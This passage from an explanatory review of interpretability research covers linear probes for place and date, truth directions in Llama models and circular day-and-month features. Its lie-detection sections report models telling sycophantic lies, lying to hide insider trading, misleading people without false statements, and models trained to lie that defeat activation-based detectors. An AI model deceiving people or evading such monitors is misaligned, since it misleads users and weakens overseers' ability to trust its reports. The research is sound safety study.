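| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.21 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.36 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article lists nearly match Llama-2-7B on dates, though no network processes the names. Barenholtz acknowledges that the lists have an advantage: someone has already worked out which person or place each name refers to, and the lists come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets. On places, the lists match Pythia less closely than their R² scores would indicate, because Pythia's typical error is only half as large.

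Barenholtz argues that the language models' lead over word lists comes mostly from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. A real map should also put places in order within a country, but even Llama-2-7B does this poorly.

Barenholtz's own follow-up analysis suggests that the models contain more detail than this. About 96% of the variation in latitude lies between countries, so a probe fitted to the whole world gains little from predicting the variation within them. He subtracted from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a place's country could predict, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. When he also subtracted what the word lists could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore hold a fair amount of local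 detail that country labels can't supply, and most of it is missing from the averaged word lists too.

The results for US places, which Barenholtz left out, support the same conclusion. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe of the same 7-billion-parameter model reached an R² of 0.799 on them. Country labels can't explain any of that, because the places are all in one country, though state labels might explain much of it.

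In a harder test, Barenholtz left out a whole continent, and all the probes did worse on it than a guess at the average coordinates would have. With the Americas missing, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude was more than 150 degrees. This counts against a single pair of directions for latitude and longitude that works everywhere, although a probe might also fail to find such a pair from four continents. On dates, the language models kept some advantage over the word lists. With long periods of history missing, Llama-2-7B still had an R² of 0.19, while the word lists fell below zero.

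### How much does spelling give away?

Place names also contain clues in their letters, such as endings like "-ville" and "-stan". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe by how much it adds to clues of this kind. The floor is the R² that a predictor can reach from some simple description of the input. For places, Garg counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name, which for "Oslo" are "os", "sl", "lo", "osl", "slo" and "oslo". The ceiling is the best R² that anyone could reach from the full input, and the gap between the two is the headroom. A probe's share of the headroom is

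(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For world places, the floor is 0.61, and Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because nobody knows its true value. Llama-2-70B's probe scored 0.91, so it recovers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the headroom between the floor and the ceiling. For US places, the floor is 0.46, and the largest model's probe recovers about 75% of the headroom. For New York, the floor is 0.33 and Llama-2-70B's probe scored 0.36, a gain of only about 4% of the headroom and within the margin of error. The 7-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.22, well below the floor. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, so the published New York scores are no evidence of a city map inside the model.

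The result depends heavily on the choice of floor. Spelling sets a fairly low one because it contains no information about what people have written about a place. If the floor were instead the article lists, which have an R² of 0.79, Llama-2-7B's share would fall from roughly 70% to about half. The lists aren't strictly a floor in Garg's sense, since they add knowledge from Wikipedia that isn't in the name. Garg recommends reporting several baselines, from weaker to stronger, when no single choice is obvious. The method also applies to other probes, including truth probes, but it only measures how surprising a probe's score is and doesn't test whether the model uses the information.

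### Learning a map from word statistics

A model trained only on text can get a map only from word associations, although Barenholtz contrasts the two. Suppose texts mention two towns together less often the farther apart the towns are. A careful reader might estimate from these frequencies that three towns are 300, 400 and 500 km from each other. Only one triangle has sides of those lengths, so the reader has a map, although it could be upside down or a mirror image. Distances between more towns would fill in more of the map.

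A map like this has no fixed orientation until someone supplies a few real coordinates. That may be why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes got the direction of a missing country roughly right but not its position. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the probe memorizes how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) supports this picture with proofs for simple word-embedding models, in which word-pair statistics are enough to produce curved, map-like sheets. Curvature could also explain the failures on missing continents, because a straight direction that fits one part of a curved sheet may point the wrong way on another.

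The word-list results therefore leave open whether a model has a map that it uses, which takes interventions to test.

### Changing dates inside a model

To look for evidence that models use their representations of space and time, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some whose activity tracked location or date for several kinds of names. In Llama-2-7B, they held one "time neuron" at several fixed values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. In all three cases, changing the neuron's value changed which decade the model predicted.

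Gurnee and Tegmark also switched off single neurons and looked for the words the model then predicted much worse. Without one "space neuron", the model's predictions worsened most for climate zone codes. Without another, the model was about a seventh as likely to predict "Europe" at the end of a phrase calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. They describe the existence of these neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. That claim seems too strong for spatial features, because climate zones and continents are regions, and switching off a neuron that encoded only a regional label would have the same effects.

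Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found a "birth year" direction in Llama-2-13B and added it in varying amounts to the activations at a person's name. As the edits grew, the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year moved from the correct 1902 to years such as 1929, 1957 and 1968. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the stated year was 0.84. The corresponding correlation for longitude was weaker, at 0.55.

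The edits had large side effects. Changing a person's birth year also shifted the year of death, which is reasonable, but some directions seem to encode little more than "a bigger number". An edit to the population of Zittau, a small German city, raised the model's answer from 40,000 to 7.5 billion. On average, edits in Llama-2-13B correlated at 0.85 with the intended property and 0.58 with the others. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.53, so the edits were barely specific to the intended property.

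In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues tested whether a model also reasons with these directions. They asked Llama-3-8B questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, and shifted the activation at the second name along one of these directions. This flipped the answer clearly more often than a shift in a random direction. The same was true for years of death, but for latitude the two kinds of shift had similar effects.

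The model had information about latitude but could hardly use it to compare places, which counts against the idea that it uses an internal map. Even with the best prompt, it correctly judged which of two places was farther north only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet a probe could read latitude from its activations with an R² above 0.8, and when asked directly, the model gave a place's latitude correctly, ignoring decimals, up to 72% of the time.

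### Changing places inside a model

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) replied to Gurnee and Tegmark in *More than Correlation*. They studied two models with under two billion parameters, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used a probe to guide changes to a city's activations, moving the probe's predicted coordinates toward or away from the true ones, then tested whether the model could still name the city's country. Accuracy fell considerably when the coordinates moved away and rose a little when they moved closer.

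Asking the model to name the country can't distinguish a map from a set of country labels. If the edit to Tokyo weakened a "Japan" label, it would shift the probe's coordinates and spoil the answer, just as moving Tokyo on a map would. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) separately argues that researchers should score an edit by how it changes the probability of a given answer, not by whether the answer is true.

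Language models probably do contain country labels, or something like them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a task of changing a city's country, continent or language inside a model without changing the other two, and existing methods can do this to some extent. This gives the country-label explanation some support, though a model could contain both labels and coordinates.

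Other experiments deal with arrangements that a model has just read about. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table". After they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and "above and left" was close to the sum of "above" and "left". In the full activations, however, the direction for "above and left" was about 66 degrees from that sum, so this simple geometry describes only a small part of what the model encodes. They also report that adding these directions to the activations influenced the model's predictions about where things were.

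Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models mostly store family trees, age orderings and similar relations as links between pairs, instead of in one coordinate system, and combine the links when a question requires it. A language model can therefore answer questions about an arrangement correctly without anything like a map. The researchers also gave a model a prompt saying that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve", taken from a prompt about another family. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so it must encode the position in the family separately from the name. These relations came from the prompt, though, and a model might well store the geography it learned in training differently.

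### What a map in use looks like

The clearest case of a map in use comes from a network that an earlier team had trained on random routes through Manhattan, not on ordinary text. Each route was given as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The network chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but the street map the team reconstructed from its routes was a tangle. The team concluded that the network was very far from having learned the true map.

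Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found an accurate map, with a direction in its activations for each of 4,516 intersections. They then changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, without changing the turns in the input, and checked whether the network's next turn would reach the destination from there. This "teleportation" worked in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. That is a lenient standard, but they also found that the network encoded the compass direction to its destination. When they set this to north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

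The illegal turns came from superposition. When the signal for the current position is weak, the network can mistake one intersection for another. Bad routes were therefore poor evidence that the network had no map. Llama-3-8B's poor latitude comparisons are likewise poor evidence that it lacks one.

A similar test for a language model would have to change a city's position without changing its country. For example, researchers could shift the model's representation of Milan to Palermo's position, along the directions their probe had found, and ask whether Milan is nearer to Zurich or Tunis. If the model uses coordinates, its answer should switch from Zurich to Tunis. If it uses only a country label, the answer should not change, because Milan and Palermo are both in Italy. Its answers about Italy's currency and language should stay the same, and an equally large change in a random direction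 should have little effect. A label for Sicily could still produce the switch, so it would be better to move the city in small steps and check whether the answer changes roughly where the city becomes nearer to Tunis than to Zurich.

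## Do language models represent truth as a single direction?

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported evidence that Llama-2 has a single direction for truth. Such a direction would have to be more abstract than a map of place names, because it applies to whole statements, and true statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words have little in common except that they are true. Later work confirmed that a single direction can separate true from false for many kinds of simple statement. But the direction changes with the layer and the wording of the prompt, and probes based on it miss some kinds of lie.

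### Where Llama-2 encodes truth

Marks and Tegmark built datasets of short, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". Other datasets contain translations of Spanish words, statements negated with "not", and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They use "truth" to mean only factual accuracy, so a wrong answer counts as false even if the model was instructed to give one.

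A probe could score well on such data by detecting probable text instead of truth. On the Spanish translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama-2-70B gives it is 0.95. On the negated translations, it is −0.89, so false statements tend to be more probable. Similarly, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" the most probable country, which would make the sentence false. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark made a dataset called "likely", which contains 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that end in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained on it learns about probability but not truth.

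To decide which activations to study, they used patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. One prompt labeled two example statements as true or false, then asked about "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, making the statement true. They ran the model on the Chicago prompt, swapped in a single activation from the Toronto prompt, and measured how far the answer moved toward "TRUE". They repeated this for each position and layer.

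In Llama-2-13B, three places mattered: the city's name, the end of the statement (including its period), and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The first probably represents the city and the last the answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth at the period.

There, true and false statements from the same dataset formed visibly separate clusters, but the direction from false to true sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for "larger than" statements was roughly opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model the two pointed the same way.

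### The mass-mean probe

A common way to fit a probe for a yes-or-no property is logistic regression, which looks for weights that make the weighted sum positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Marks and Tegmark point out that this method can miss the direction for truth even when there is one.

In a made-up example, each activation vector has two entries. A true statement adds (1, 0) to the vector, and a false one adds (−1, 0). The city in the statement also adds (2, 2) if it is large, (−2, −2) if it is small and nothing if it is medium-sized.

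| | Small city | Medium city | Large city |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (−1, −2) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| False | (−3, −2) | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) |

The first entry alone doesn't separate true statements from false ones, because it is −1 for a true statement about a small city and 1 for a false statement about a large one. The first entry minus the second is always 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). This direction cancels out the size of the city, but it is 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

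The mass-mean probe just subtracts the mean activation of the false statements, μ⁻, from the mean activation of the true ones, μ⁺:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

In the example, this gives (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which is the truth direction, because city size averages out within each group. But θ misclassifies two of the six cases. For new data similar to the training data, Marks and Tegmark therefore use θᵀΣ⁻¹x instead of θᵀx, where x is the activation and Σ describes how its entries vary together within each group. This correction restores the tilt for classifying statements, but θ remains the candidate for the direction the model uses.

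The difference matters for interventions. Adding (2, 0) to the average false statement turns it into the average true one. Adding (1, −1) changes the regression probe's output by the same amount, but (1, −1) is (2, 0) plus (−1, −1), so it also shifts the representation toward a smaller city.

### Transfer and interventions

In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations as true or false, whichever method Marks and Tegmark used to fit them. Probes trained on the "likely" text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes can't be detecting only probability.

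Garg, whose floor method was mentioned earlier in connection with place names, has since tested how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true. Within the number datasets, a predictor that uses only letters and words reaches an accuracy of 0.97–0.99, so training and testing a probe on them reveals very little about whether the model represents truth. But when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, this predictor scores 0.49, no better than chance, while the published probes score 0.97. This is good evidence that the probes detect something more general than wording, though it might not be truth itself.

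Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They asked it to label a Spanish translation as true or false. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements, or subtracted it at the end of true ones. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does statements that are actually true, or vice versa. For example, if the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, an intervention that raises the second figure to 0.42 covers 1.02 of the 1.2 gap and scores 0.85.

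| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
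| "Likely" text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| "Likely" text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The mass-mean directions have far larger effects in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the larger model their advantage is mostly limited to making false statements look true. A probe's accuracy also reveals little about whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. In the smaller model, the mass-mean direction from the number comparisons sorts the translations almost perfectly but scores only 0.26 at making false ones look true.

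In the "likely" rows, a direction that separates probable from improbable text still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model, even though it sorts true from false badly overall. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may come from the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability on the translations, but they list it as an open question. Because they tested the interventions only on these translations, we can't tell from the results whether the model responded to truth or to something closer to probability. A test on negated translations, where truth and probability diverge, would have been more convincing.

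### Why "not" confuses a probe

Marks and Tegmark included negations partly because of a result from a few months earlier. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had rebuilt a truth probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell on an earlier Llama model. Depending on the layer, the probe was right about 81–83% of scientific facts but only 37–41% of their negations, which is worse than chance. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to only 53–60%.

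Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) argued in *Truth is Universal* that language models represent truth along two directions. One tracks truth in all statements, and the other tracks truth but flips its sign when the statement contains a negation. In a made-up example, the first entry of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second entry is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, with the signs swapped if the statement contains "not".

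- "Paris is in France" is (1, 2).
- "Paris is in Japan" is (−1, −2).
- "Paris is not in Japan" is (1, −2).
- "Paris is not in France" is (−1, 2).

A mass-mean probe trained on the first two statements learns a direction proportional to (1, 2). It misclassifies both negations, scoring the true one 1 − 4 = −3 and the false one −1 + 4 = 3. If the second entry were half as large, the probe would learn (1, 1) and score both negations 0. When trained on all four statements, it learns (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

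Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on this idea and trained it on simple affirmative and negated statements. According to the summary of *Truth is Universal*, the detector classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. In 52 realistic scenarios where the model lied, for example because it had been given a reason to, the detector was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression. A reader asked whether the general direction is a basic feature or a mixture of others that happens to work on the data tested. Bürger answered that they couldn't rule out a mixture, but the direction had kept working on new topics and sentence types.

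Other papers have found a similar general pattern with additional components. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports three perpendicular directions in Llama-2: one for whether a statement is true, one for whether it would be true without its "not", and one for the "not" itself. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured how well a single axis separates true from false statements in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The axis reached 0.938 and a full linear probe reached 0.989, so the axis missed some of the information.

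### Layers, harder questions and instructions

The two directions may be a stage in the model's processing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, probes trained on statements about cities separated other true and false city statements almost perfectly. But up to about layer 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false negation above every true one. At layer 7, the direction that flips with "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. In later layers, the general direction explained the larger share.

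This fits what Marks and Tegmark had seen in Llama-2-13B. The directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in the early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers encode something like how closely words are associated, such as "Paris" and "France", which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

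Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model therefore encodes something about whether the count is right, but along a different direction for lists of five than for lists of two. Arithmetic probes showed a similar decline, scoring below 0.65 on sums with three operations after training on sums with two.

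The failures on arithmetic are harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could do the calculations. If it can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), it has no answer to encode. The harder statements are also longer, and length alone could affect the results.

Even the prompt changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction was nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. But with such instructions, probes trained on arithmetic worked better on facts. For probes trained on sums with two operations, the average AUROC on simple facts rose from a much weaker level to 0.96. The model is about to answer the question when this prompt ends, so the probes may partly be detecting its upcoming answer.

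### Lies told to please the user

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had also found that truth probes transfer well to simple logical variations of a statement, but less well to question-answering tests. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, went further and argued that the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. They studied whether the model's own answers are correct, which is related to, but not the same as, whether a statement it reads is true.

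Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. It also worked on some earlier tests in which a model lies to reach a goal, such as hiding insider trading.

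The probes failed on sycophantic lies, which a model tells to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues collected these by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. The probes' AUROC on these cases was about 0.55, barely above guessing.

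Some of these cases may not be lies, because a model that switches to an expert's answer may have been persuaded. In that case, a truth probe should not flag the answer. Still, a probe trained on these cases separated them from the controls almost perfectly, so the model encodes some difference between giving in and keeping its original answer.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together also did well on each kind, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of data often fails to find it. A general direction does exist in the sense that one direction works across all the data, but the model may still lack a general notion of truth. Suppose a model stores the truth of facts in one entry and honesty toward the user in another. Adding the two entries would sort facts and sycophantic lies correctly, even if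 the model never combined them. Ying and colleagues also raise this possibility.

Their reply to the claim about perpendicular directions is more persuasive. Ordinary angles count every entry equally, even those that hardly vary in real activations. Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, which makes them look almost opposite. But if the second entry is always 0, both probes give exactly the same answers. For probe directions a and b, Ying and colleagues therefore use

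similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ is now the covariance of the test data, so that entries count according to how much they vary. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

They also found narrower directions alongside the general ones. After they removed the general directions from the activations, probes could still separate true from false statements within each kind of data, but the new directions were close to useless on other kinds. Training a model to be a chatbot seems to widen some of the gaps between kinds of data. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama-70B model but only 0.62 in the chat version.

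Interventions gave little support to the general direction. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Ying and colleagues measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to a factual question to that of a plausible wrong one. Shifting activations along the narrow directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, or about 5% better odds. Shifting them along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction was also trained on sycophantic lies, which may have made it less suitable for factual questions. Marks and Tegmark found much larger effects, but in a different test, in which the model labeled a statement it had just read. A model might well use a truth direction to judge statements but not to choose its own answers.

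### Why a model would learn to encode truth

Much of the text that language models learn to predict is false, so it isn't obvious why they would represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that doing so helps with prediction because false statements tend to appear together. For example, a writer who says that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

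They tested the idea in a small transformer with artificial data. Each example gives a subject and its attribute, then a second subject and attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Both attributes are right in most examples and random in the rest. If a model detects that the first attribute is wrong, it can assign a lower probability to the right second one. With very many attributes, this lowers the loss by 1 bit per prediction if half of the examples are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

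In a simplified version with one layer, the network notices the error by cancellation:

1. At "France", it adds the expected attribute and subtracts the subject: + Paris − France.
2. At "Paris", it does the reverse: + France − Paris. The two contributions cancel out.
3. If the second word is "Rome" instead, the contributions are + Paris − France + Italy − Rome, and nothing cancels.
4. A normalization step then scales the whole list of numbers to a fixed length. After a true pair there is less in the list, so what remains comes out larger, including the prediction for the second attribute.

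The network is therefore more confident after a true statement than after a false one. The scaling also makes true and false examples linearly separable. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in this construction, without normalization, no linear probe could separate them at the first attribute.

In a version where training could change every part of the network and 99% of the examples were true, the network memorized the attributes within about 1,000 training steps but began to encode truth only after about 7,500, and did so abruptly. The delay resembles grokking, except that the network's predictions on its training data could still improve. When every example was true, this version never learned to encode truth, as expected.

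The evidence from real text and full-scale models is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But this label generally applies to events that the text says did not happen, as in "the minister did not resign", so the result is more about denials than false claims.

In a more relevant test on Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a factual prompt was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements tended to make the correct answer more likely again. This fits the theory, though Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as only one of several that could produce a truth direction.

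### Truth, common belief and the model's beliefs

In this theory, "true" means whatever attribute usually follows a subject in the training data. If most texts repeated the same myth, the network would encode the myth as true. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that probes can't rule this out. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and such statements are nearly always widely believed, easy to check and found in textbooks. A probe that detects any of those properties will score as well as one that detects truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

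Methods that don't use labels have the same problem. One such method looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, the probe in one layer met this condition by giving sentences without "not" an average of 0.97 and sentences with "not" an average of 0.04, regardless of their content. Its accuracy was 50–57%. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would also pass this check, because the probabilities of any claim and its opposite add up to 1.

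Even a probe that predicts truth may not read the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. You could predict prices perfectly by reversing his advice, but your predictions wouldn't be his beliefs. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they require that a representation carry information about the property it represents, that the model use that information, and that the representation can be wrong.

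The Llama-2 interventions partly meet the second condition. The third requires statements that the model gets wrong, which Marks and Tegmark deliberately avoided. A model also has no information about whether some statements are true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes probes with more than two classes, which could account for such cases.

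### What truth probes can do for lie detection

The results so far suggest that a truth probe can help catch plain false statements similar to those in its training data. The probe is much less reliable when a model lies for a new reason or has learned to treat falsehoods differently.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested this on a large scale. When prompts led 31 models to lie, four kinds of lie detector worked better on more capable models. But Cooney also trained 13 models to lie, and used their written reasoning to verify that they believed something else. Every detector that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning stayed at 82% accuracy, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose reasoning showed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is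 lying, though they may help alongside other tools.

Role-play can also cause problems for truth probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models answered questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. The researchers ran eight published probes on 8,916 of the answers, and many failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. Lennart Bürger, who helped develop the two-direction detector, co-wrote the paper.

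A model can also deceive without saying anything false. For example, a model that hasn't tested some code might, when asked if it has, reply that the code "follows standard practice". *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models reliably mislead people without making false statements. A probe for false statements isn't designed to detect this kind of deception.

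Accuracy on balanced tests can also overstate how useful a detector would be. Suppose a detector is right 94% of the time about both lies and honest answers, and a model lies in 1,000 of a million answers. The detector catches 940 of the lies but also flags 59,940 honest answers, so about 98% of its alarms are false. It could still be useful if a slower check followed each alarm, but an alarm alone would not be enough to accuse a model of lying. A low score on an unfamiliar kind of question would not prove that the answer is honest, either.

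## Circles and helices for days, months and numbers

The searches for latitude and truth assumed that a model stores each property along a single direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this assumption. It holds that every feature is one direction and that an activation is the sum of a few such features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue against the first claim. Their main counterexample is the days of the week. A circle keeps each day next to the days before and after it, while a line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighboring days farthest apart.

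The paper's earlier title said that not all features are "linear", which started a debate about the word. A circle lies in a flat plane, and a linear probe can read both of its coordinates. Engels and colleagues agree, and claim only that one direction isn't enough to represent it.

### When a circle is more than two directions

Any two ordinary features span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to recognize a feature that is really two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, while two dog breeds, such as poodle and beagle, might never be active together. If no rotation and shift splits the feature this way, it is irreducible.

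Some circles are reducible, meaning they can be split into independent features. Suppose a model puts winter, spring, summer and autumn at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). After the axes are turned 45 degrees, one coordinate shows whether the season is winter or spring, and the other shows whether it is spring or summer. If the seasons are equally common, knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other, so this circle is only two independent yes-or-no features. The seven days of the week can't be split this way, because independent coordinates would put the points on a rectangular grid, and the only such grid with seven points is a single row.

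Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores:

- The separability index measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other, using the rotation at which it reveals least. A score near zero means the feature splits into independent parts.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around some line. It is high for features like dog breeds, because most dogs score zero on any one breed. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle it is only 2/7, or 29%.

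They looked for candidates with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could describe a circle with two dictionary entries, but both would usually be active at once, and training penalizes every active entry. Learning many entries spaced around the circle and using one at a time incurs a smaller penalty. Neighboring entries then point in similar directions, so grouping similar entries should recover the whole circle.

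In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues grouped the entries into 1,000 clusters and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. They had already spotted circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century by eye, and the two scores together ranked those clusters 9th, 28th and 15th. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and don't know whether few exist or the method misses them.

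### Do models calculate with the circle?

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many answers were right.

| | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

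GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so having a circle isn't enough to do the task.

In the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the name of the day or month. For example, they moved Monday's point on the circle to Thursday's and set everything else in the activation to its average, which should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle. The plane from the sparse autoencoder also did well. It came from layer 8 but still worked at layer 6, where a probe fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

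These results are strong, but they only show that the models read the starting day from this plane. A model could use seven well-separated points as labels without rotating anything.

Engels and colleagues also found weak evidence that the circle is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that it means much. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. They also asked the model what hour a train leaves on a given day. Moving the day's representation halfway to its neighbor changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most, while moving it equally far in a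 direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation toward the center of the circle instead of along the edge, so the gaps between days don't represent uncertainty either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle works more like seven separate states. They point out that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as color might behave differently.

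Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only then turns 14 into February. They showed this by copying part of the activation between prompts:

1. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".
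2. When they copied from a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the ordinary sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never answered with a month.
3. For questions about months that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. The model had added correctly and then failed to convert 30 into a month.

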